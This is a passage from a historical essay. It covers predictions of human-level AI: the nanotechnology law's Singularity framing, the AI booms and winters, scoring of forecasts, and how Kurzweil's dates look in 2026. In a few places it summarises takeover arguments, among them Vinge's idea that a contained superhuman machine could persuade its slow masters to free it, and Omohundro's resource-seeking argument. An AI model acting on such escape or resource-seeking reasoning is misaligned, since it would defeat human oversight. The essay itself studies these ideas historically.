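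Nanotechnology and AI were also more closely linked than the reference to science fiction suggests. The initiative's own definition of nanotechnology covers computer chips with parts smaller than 100 nanometres, and such chips now run every leading AI system. A committee that noticed this in 2006 would still have known very little about how to control a superhuman machine.

### The Singularity as a stage of nanotechnology

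The Joint Economic Committee's 2007 study, subtitled *The Future is Coming Sooner Than You Think*, treated the same ideas very differently. It appeared under the name of Jim Saxton, the committee's senior Republican. It took four stages of development from Mihail Roco, an official who had led coordination of the national programme, and added a "possible fifth".

| Stage | Dates | Examples in the study |
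|---|---|---|
| Passive nanostructures | 2000–2005 | Transparent sunscreen, stiffer tennis rackets |
| Active nanostructures | 2005–2010 | Particles that find cancer cells and release a drug |
| Systems of nanosystems | 2010–2015 | Frameworks that assemble themselves and support new bone |
| Molecular nanosystems | 2015–2020 | Devices that repair the DNA of damaged cells |
| The Singularity | 2020 and beyond | Machines whose discoveries are too complex for people |

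In this table Kurzweil's most radical prediction looks like the next step after a series of ordinary products. The study allowed for readers who did not believe in the Singularity, but it explained the idea by wrongly stating that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where growth is "almost infinite". Something that doubles every two years keeps growing by about 41% a year and is always finite. A quantity can reach infinity by a particular date only if its doubling time keeps shrinking, as it does in Chalmers's speed explosion.

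The study then considered Joy's fear that a superior intelligence might not act in our interest. It gave much more credit to Joy's sense of where technology was heading than to his predictions of harm, arguing that the benefits of past technologies had vastly outweighed their dangers and that society had found ways to manage even the worst. It added that people quickly notice and correct any technology that causes serious harm. These are fair points about asbestos or unsafe cars, but they do not answer an argument about a machine that people could no longer correct, and the study did not explain why such a machine would remain under control.

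The scientists had rejected molecular manufacturing and grey goo together, but the Joint Economic Committee presented machines more intelligent than people as a serious possibility and dismissed only the danger. The futurists' confidence cannot have been its reason for ignoring the warning, since it repeated their most confident prediction. Its general faith in technology is a better explanation.

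It also reported that policymakers were holding "relatively little serious debate" about long-term threats to human existence. Most of the discussion concerned nanoparticles and public participation. Sherman kept trying, and in 2007 he gave a speech called "Engineered Intelligence: Creating a Successor Species". The published text, *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), quotes Peterson on why an accurate picture of the future should look like science fiction.

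The law's words about AI do not appear to have led to any research on AI risk. The National Research Council recommended none. The Congressional Research Service's 2015 list of the programme's main policy challenges included health, technical standards, patents and worker training, but not superhuman AI. Roco (2023), reviewing the programme's first 20 years, named AI among the fields whose combination with nanotechnology had "opened new horizons". Social scientists at two programme-funded university centres may have discussed superhuman AI, but nothing suggests that they studied how to control it.

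Congress never repealed the provisions. Both were still in the Act after its most recent amendment, in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

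## Earlier AI booms and what researchers learned from them

AI researchers had reasons to distrust talk of superhuman machines. Several founders of their field had predicted such machines, sometimes by specific dates, which had passed without the machines appearing. The field boomed in the 1950s and 1960s and again in the 1980s. After each boom, funders cut funding for parts of the field, though historians disagree about how severe the first setback was.

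### The founders' predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist who helped found AI research, told a meeting of operations researchers that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He then made four predictions for the next ten years. The first, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), was that a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it. He also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics would take seriously. Asked about the chess prediction four decades later, Simon (1998) recommended reading the whole original article to understand the reasons for it.

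Simon was right that a computer could beat the world chess champion, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't do it until 1997, thirty years after his deadline, and White House officials were still citing his missed prediction in 2016. Many early researchers also thought that a program able to play great chess would contain the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

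Some of the most quoted predictions are less reliable. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of them to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, doubts *Life* magazine's 1970 report that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The article also credited a robot with abilities it did not have and gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

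Muehlhauser also questions the usual reading of Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. But comparative advantage depends on relative cost. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. Machines able to do every job could likewise leave some of the work to people, so Simon may have meant "any work" literally. He also wrote that year that machines would match the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade, as the historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM.

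### How widespread the confidence was

Most early AI papers made no forecast of human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser suggests that many of their writers may have been sceptical, since people who expect slow progress have less reason to publish a prediction.

Some scientists expressed doubts openly. At a 1961 panel, Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more optimistic. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and added, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought tasks such as translation might need a new type of computer. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued at length that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers barely answered him. Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus largely right but admits this is easier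 to see in hindsight.

The best evidence of ordinary researchers' views is a 1972 survey by Donald Michie, who ran an AI laboratory in Edinburgh. Of the 60 or so British and American computer scientists who answered, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, fifty years, was further off than in almost all later surveys. However, the form offered only about five choices, so someone who thought 35 years likely may have ticked fifty. The survey also took place 16 years after the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College, so respondents may have lost their early hopes by then, and their answers cannot show what they would have said in 1960.

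A few prominent researchers were the most overconfident. Simon, Minsky and McCarthy founded the three leading American laboratories, so their forecasts influenced the field's reputation far more than their colleagues' silence did.

### The reviews of 1966 and 1973

The first disappointment came in machine translation. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English using 250 words and six grammar rules. *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment Demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that this small experiment led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future. Ten years later, the American government agencies funding machine translation research were worried about its slow progress and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it.

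In 1966 the committee concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", as Hutchins (2014) recounts. Some government offices were already using machine translation, and many readers were content with rough translations that arrived quickly. But researchers had promised fully automatic, good-quality translation. As in other promise–requirement cycles, that promise became the standard for judging their work, and their results fell far short of it.

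ALPAC (1966) still recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. It wanted large projects because work with "miniature models of language" had been "seriously deceptive", a description that fits the 1954 demonstration well. Scientists and the public mostly took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for some twenty years and that an interest in the subject became "almost shameful". In another history, *Machine Translation*, Hutchins writes that most funding stopped for a decade.

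The rest of AI depended on a few sponsors. The largest was the US defence department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. MIT alone received $2.2 million from the agency in 1963, according to Techopedia.

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but opposed funding an ambitious general science of machine intelligence that would unite the two. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, so the cuts may not have been a verdict on the founders' predictions.

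American researchers lost funding for a different reason. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, because the Vietnam War had made members uneasy about the military's power over universities. The law would have affected AI laboratories even if they had kept all their promises.

Haigh doubts that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American society for AI specialists rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. Researchers at the few laboratories with big defence contracts suffered most, and they were also the most likely to write memoirs. Membership measures interest, though, and a field can attract more people while its leading laboratories have less to spend. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who lived through the period, nonetheless called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

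### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The boom of the 1980s had a narrower aim and centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The best-known example, R1 (later XCON), began with 480 rules and worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, said R1 and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and former student of Simon's, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal the judgement of a highly skilled professional.

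In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for expert systems. Britain restored much of the money it had cut after Lighthill's report. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

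Few of these promises concerned machines as intelligent as people. Muehlhauser knows of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on trends in computing power, not on expert systems. The most ambitious exception was Cyc, a project to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. In his second article, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports that the project's leader, Doug Lenat, estimated this would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc still exists and has 30 million rules, but it never achieved its original aim.

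### The 1984 panel and the winter that followed

The second AI boom worried researchers who remembered the first. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a panel discussed what would happen if expectations were too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that he did not think likely: DARPA's vehicles would fail to drive, Japan would give up, the start-ups would close, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

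The panellists disagreed about whether and how disappointment would lead to cuts. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought that newspapers and the public hardly mattered. He feared that large companies would hire people with little training in AI, get poor results and complain to senior officials at the defence department. John McDermott, R1's designer, replied that customers whose hopes were too high would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but government funding to continue and probably grow.

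Events were closer to Drew McDermott's worst case. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of that year. According to *AI winter*, a chronology of the period, the Strategic Computing Initiative also cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, and Japan's project quietly dropped its original goals in the 1990s. By 2010, English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

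Expert systems failed commercially even where they worked, because few companies could afford to maintain them. By 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation needed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. The decline was not universal. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea over the same years, and that later work built on some of the vehicle research DARPA had funded.

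### What researchers did differently

Researchers became much more reluctant to say when machines would match people. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that it would take between five and 500 years and required "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. A forecast that wide could not embarrass him, but it was also useless to officials for planning. At the 1984 panel Schank recalled a colleague warning him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. He had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years, and he told the audience that he had not.

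Researchers also changed what they called their work. In the 1980s promoters often presented "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". The new name soon raised expectations of its own. Schank described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems and believed they contained everything a human expert knew. When Schank said nobody could do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. A man from a large company then told the panel that his group was already moving to "knowledge systems" and "trying to drop the term 'AI'".

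The researchers who kept working on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, often called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. They did not necessarily do so out of embarrassment. Haigh explains that "AI" had by then come to mean programs built from explicit rules, so the term no longer described their work.

Many researchers also chose narrower goals, partly out of caution about their reputations. Nilsson gave another reason, that general intelligent systems had turned out to be very hard to build. Sponsors also wanted useful products. Schank thought the change had gone too far and complained that students were coming to believe a doctorate meant building another expert system.

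*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos's 2023 Edinburgh thesis, examined how far these habits persisted. It compares documents from 1960–75 and 1980–90 with interviews of 25 British AI specialists, mostly from 2017 to 2019, when interest in AI was high again. The specialists said that hype could harm their research because people might expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted making slightly exaggerated promises to win funding, which is believable because people tend to understate their own exaggerations. The interviews suggest that researchers had learned to avoid the grandest claims but still felt pressure to exaggerate smaller ones.

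Galanos objects to the idea of AI winters because AI is a bundle of technologies, some of which kept improving when funding was low, and because the metaphor implies that winters return like seasons. In Galanos's account, hype moves between social groups instead of disappearing. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024) suggest in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* that the promises keep coming back because "AI" is such a loose term that people can attach the hope of a general intelligence to a highly specialised program. The same looseness had made the field easy for Lighthill to criticise, because he could ask what a particular program had to do with intelligence in general.

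### Counting the old predictions

Critics often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

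About a third of the predictions were for AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after they were made (21 of the 62 classed as expert and 13 of the 33 others). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones. They found little support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates were within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

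The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The two researchers had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and Kurzweil, Good and others appeared on both sides. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation:

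| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but predicting that AI was "twenty years away" seems to have been much more common among futurists and researchers trying to build general intelligence than among other AI researchers.

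AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different fault in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of forecasters predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all the 1980 predictions have failed, along with two thirds of those from 1990 and one third of those from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Because short forecasts fail first, failed predictions should have shorter timelines on average than predictions as a whole. If the two groups look alike, as Armstrong and Sotala found, forecasting habits have probably changed over time.

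AI Impacts, Grace's research group, also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person, which left 65 entries. Predictions from before and after 2000 then looked similar. The six from before 1980 were more optimistic, all naming dates sooner than the median of 30 years away. If each were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, all six would fall on the sooner side 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also reports that people who volunteer a date in public tend to name one about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. The published record therefore makes researchers as a group look more optimistic than they were.

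A forecaster can reasonably keep moving a predicted date back. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year should give even odds that it arrives within about 23 years. If it has not arrived ten years later and nothing else has changed, they should still give even odds that it arrives within the next 23 years. Forecasters who gave a date without odds cannot easily use this defence.

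### What became of the early warnings

Warnings about superhuman machines existed throughout these decades. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that played draughts, published a rebuttal the same year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its instructions. This did not address Wiener's worry that a machine would carry out the wrong instructions exactly as given.

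Good repeatedly predicted when the intelligence explosion would come. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant some time between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected the explosion in 1978, and by 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his central date had moved 16 years later. His feedback argument stayed the same, but a reader who judged him by his predicted dates would have had good reason to stop listening.

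Other scientists set the danger aside because the machines were so weak. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was a problem "a long way in the future", if people ever had to face it at all. Given the programs of the time, his view of the timing was reasonable.

Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, said on a 1984 AAAI panel that the public worried about surveillance, lost jobs and a world run by rigid machines. He urged researchers to take a position on these fears, as physicists had on arms control. The other panellists did not take up the suggestion and spent the session on funding, training and customers' expectations. AAAI did not hold a panel on AI's long-term future until 2009.

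By the 1990s, most AI researchers had spent two decades avoiding the question of when machines would match people, but futurists were willing to answer it. In that decade a close-knit group of futurists began to discuss human-level AI and the singularity on internet mailing lists, and Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned collection to members of this group. He cautions that people with ties to the group gathered the data and may have missed forecasts made elsewhere.

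## What futurists predicted from 2000 to 2015 and what happened

The futurists who kept naming dates for superhuman AI differed in how sure they claimed to be and in whether they thought people should look forward to it.

### Kurzweil's schedule

Ray Kurzweil was the most precise of them and the most widely read. He was already a successful inventor, whose work included a reading machine for blind people. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave a timetable for human-level AI:

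- By 2010, supercomputers would have the processing power of a human brain.
- By 2020, so would machines the size of a personal computer.
- By the mid-2020s, researchers would have effective software models of human intelligence.
- By the end of the 2020s, computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

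He put the Singularity itself in 2045. MIT Libraries (2011) repeated both 2029 and 2045 in a short notice of the book.

The timetable depends on Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". He argued that progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps build the next, and he estimated that its rate doubles every decade. When a Nobel laureate told him that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed about the amount of work but said it would take only 25 years. That figure follows if progress runs at twice the starting rate for ten years, four times for the next ten, and eight times for the last five, which adds 20, 40 and 40 years of progress. But each decade reaches its assumed rate only at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the same work takes about 30 years.

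AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he arrived at 2045:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy a computer that performs 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines will together perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. That is roughly the total for all living human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each year's new machines will then have a billion times the power of all human brains.

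Computing power per dollar has to double about 30 times in some 13 years, or once every five months, to get from the first step to the third. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year, but he expected it to keep shrinking. His date depends on setting the threshold at a billion, and AI Impacts objects that he gave no reason for choosing that number. Machines that matched all human brains in the early 2030s would presumably change the world too. Kurzweil also argued that software would improve quickly, but he didn't calculate whether it would be ready in time.

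Ray Kurzweil expressed very little doubt about his predictions. He wrote that he could understand why many observers did not accept the "obvious implications" of his law of accelerating returns, and he attributed experts' caution to "scientist's pessimism". He bet Mitchell Kapor, another computing pioneer, $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical account of such hopes, describes his certainty that technology will soon bring back his dead father, and objects that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain. Grief may explain why he wanted early dates, but it is not evidence that they were wrong.

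### Less certain dates

In 1993, Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised" if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such machines within the next thirty. Vinge also said he might be wrong if single brain cells compute far more than most people assumed. In that case, engineers would fall well short of the brain's power, and computer hardware would improve more slowly from the early 2000s. Readers could therefore check his reasoning long before 2030.

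The researcher Ben Garfinkel writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that until at least 1999, when Eliezer Yudkowsky was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and human extinction as the default result. Garfinkel's understanding is that this fear was a major justification for founding the Singularity Institute. The institute first planned to build a superhuman AI itself, as the only defence against nanotechnology. In 2001 it estimated that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but called this only a guess.

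Yudkowsky later disowned everything he had written up to 2001. By 2010 the institute gave no date and had rejected Kurzweil's forecasting method. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed "new insight" and that faster chips would not solve.

Nick Bostrom was the most cautious of the four. In 1997 he made a case for superhuman AI by about 2033, but he later added a postscript saying that one could also argue against it and that he put the probability below 50%. In his 2014 book, he gave human-level AI a fair chance of arriving by mid-century but allowed that it could come much sooner or much later.

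| Forecaster | Forecast | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Would be "surprised" otherwise |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology by 2010 | "No later than" |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | Its own superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020 | "Only a guess" |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, Singularity in 2045 | A $20,000 bet on 2029 |
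| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI by mid-century | A fair chance |

### Optimists and warners on the same platform

These writers disagreed mainly about control. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and thought that superhuman intelligences would be "devoted servants" even to those who declined. He quoted Good on the last invention that people need ever make, but left out the condition that the machine be docile. He also wrote that the Singularity would increase people's power to do harm, and included a chapter on the risks of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. But he expected defences to improve along with the dangers, as he had told Congress in 2003.

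Vinge doubted that anyone could contain a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A prisoner with years to think could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to freedom. He also argued that building strict rules into the machine would not work, because they would make it less capable and competitors would build one without them. Although he was enthusiastic about technology, Vinge admitted that he would sometimes have preferred to consider all this from a thousand years away.

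From 2006 to 2012 the optimists and those who warned spoke at the same conference, the Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute held the first one with Stanford University in May 2006. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Drexler and Yudkowsky all spoke, as did critics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Kurzweil was also a director of the institute from 2007 to 2010, and his website republished Vinge's essay as *What is the Singularity?*

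They also shared donors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for the first Summit and was for years one of the institute's largest donors. In 2006 he also pledged $3.5 million to a foundation trying to reverse human ageing. A wealthy person who believed technology would soon transform the world had reason to support both causes.

The Summits gave the warnings an audience that the institute could hardly have attracted alone. At the 2007 meeting, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro presented *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of the argument that machines with almost any goal would seek resources. Chalmers spoke in 2009, the year before he published his reconstruction of the argument for an intelligence explosion. But audiences would also have heard that they might never have to die, and anyone who found that absurd might have trusted the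 other speakers less.

Kurzweil also had a business interest in his forecasts. By 2010, Singularity University was charging executives $15,000 for nine days of training. The Singularity Institute sold no such training, but it shared a conference and the word "singularity" with people who did. Some critics still treat them all as a single movement. In 2025, Grba placed Kurzweil's Singularity and Bostrom's warnings in one tradition of unfounded speculation.

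### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book made enough predictions for 2009 that other people could check his record. He scored it himself first, and early in 2010 he judged 102 of 108 predictions correct or nearly so, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie. By that October he counted 147 predictions, and in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" because they were only a few years away, 17 partially correct and three wrong.

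In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same book's predictions into 172 statements and asked other people to score them. As *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* explains, volunteers from two online forums received the statements in random order and rated each on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, making 531 ratings. A second group took part through Youtopia, a volunteering website. Predictions for 2009 counted if they had come true by 2011. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 ratings.

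| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The remaining statements were partly right or too unclear to judge.

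Much of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and the volunteers' comes from how he read his own predictions. He had written that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he counted devices carried in shirt pockets. He had also predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and he counted that as correct because a few existed. Armstrong told his volunteers to read each statement as someone in 1999 would have understood it and to give no benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil also counted 12 predictions that he expected to come true soon, but they explain little of the gap, because his score would still be 78% without them.

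Rennie found the same problem in a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming so small that they would be part of clothes and surroundings. Rennie replied that if smartphones count as a success, the prediction had come true before Kurzweil made it, because they were already on sale. Some other claims were plainly wrong. The New Atlantis cited one that the *Forbes* writer Alex Knapp had found, a prediction that economic growth would continue through 2009, a year of deep recession.

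The volunteers' percentages are rough too. One volunteer rated the statement that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel as false, and the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true. The second was much easier to predict but counted equally. Some predictions also depend on one another, so a single mistake about hardware may appear as four wrong answers. The volunteers came mostly from forums for people interested in the future, and some may not have known about the newest products.

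The scores also lack a baseline, because nobody knows how well an ordinary engineer would have done with equally specific predictions in 1999. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate. That seems fair, and it gave listeners good reason to discount his certainty heavily but less reason to ignore his predictions.

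Many people heard only the 86% score Kurzweil gave his own predictions. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that admirers often repeat this figure, and quotes Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's co-founder at Singularity University, calling it "stunning".

### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 now looks close to right. In 2010 Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the timetable highly unrealistic. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute Turing tests took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires much longer interviews and runs until the end of 2029. The period Vinge predicted also has four years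 left.

Several of Kurzweil's smaller predictions about software came true late. He expected telephones that translate speech to be common by 2009, and Rennie warned that any business counting on such phones could be in trouble. Today an ordinary phone can translate a conversation. Kurzweil also predicted that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, though in 1999 much of the field thought they were a dead end. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or biology. For instance, he expected manufacturers to make chips from carbon nanotubes by 2019, but they were still using silicon.

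Kurzweil's predictions for nanotechnology and medicine have done much worse. No one has built the self-replicating nanomachines that he expected by about 2030, or the blood-cell-sized robots that were to reverse ageing and extend the brain. In 2003 he told Congress that nanotechnology would keep people healthy indefinitely, but no treatment comes close. He also predicted that a drug that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight would take five to ten years to develop, while James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, thought it would take fifty. Current weight-loss drugs arrived later than Kurzweil predicted and work mainly by making people eat less.

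Kurzweil argued that medicine was becoming an information technology and would therefore improve exponentially. The cost of reading DNA did fall very quickly. But while a company can copy a better program onto a million machines in a day, researchers testing a treatment have to wait to see whether patients recover or fall ill, and a faster computer does not shorten that wait. More than twenty years passed between the first attempt at gene therapy and its first European approval.

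The earliest warnings were no more accurate than the promises about nanotechnology. By the end of 2010, no one had developed either the nanotechnology Yudkowsky had feared or the AI his institute had hoped to build. Bostrom's estimate is harder to score because he allowed for almost any date. That kept him from being badly wrong, but it also gave readers little guidance on when to act.

Kurzweil has kept his main dates. The publisher of his book *The Singularity is Nearer* credits his earlier books with first predicting human-level AI by 2029. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* says his tone has hardly changed in twenty years, though he now expects the Singularity sometime in the 2040s.

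### Being right and having good reasons

A forecast can come true for reasons the forecaster never considered. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most teaching would happen with the student and teacher in different places. This was false in 2019 but true in much of the world by the spring of 2020, because schools had closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. That outcome is not a reason to put more trust in his predictions about education.

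Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI is a mixed case. He was wrong about how AI would advance. He expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out how each region functions and copy it in software, which they have not done. In 2024 scientists completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has around 86 billion. Researchers built the systems that now prove theorems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and then on problems with checkable answers.

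Kurzweil was right, though, that cheaper computing would matter a great deal. Neural networks improved greatly as companies trained larger ones on more data, at a scale that would have cost far too much in 2005. His reasoning on this point was better than that of the Singularity Institute, which in 2010 played down the importance of faster chips. The institute was partly right, since the new networks also needed new designs and training methods. It had become more careful about dates, but it underestimated how much progress could come from computing power.

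Computing power alone had never been enough to predict when machines would match human intelligence. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a machine would need to perform 10 trillion operations per second to match the human brain, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it by 2002, but nobody knew how to make them think. The same argument could not justify Kurzweil's confidence in 2029, even if that date turns out to be correct. When dozens of people publish dates, some will also come close by luck.

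A careful reader in 2005 could have accepted that computing would keep getting cheaper, doubted the plan for copying the brain, and concluded that human-level AI within 25 years was possible but far from certain. That possibility was reason enough to start studying how to control such AI. A reader who rejected Kurzweil's date for human-level AI because he also promised to defeat death would have been right to doubt the promise about death, but would have missed the more important question about AI.

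## How AI researchers responded from 2000 to 2015

While futurists were naming dates, many AI researchers thought that human-level machines were at least half a century away or impossible. In July 2006, two months after the first Singularity Summit, Dartmouth College held a conference to mark fifty years since the workshop that founded the field. The audience included many prominent researchers, along with graduate students and a few theorists. The organisers asked them for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained some of them and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

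Researchers were once less sure that the question could wait. In his 1972 survey, Donald Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

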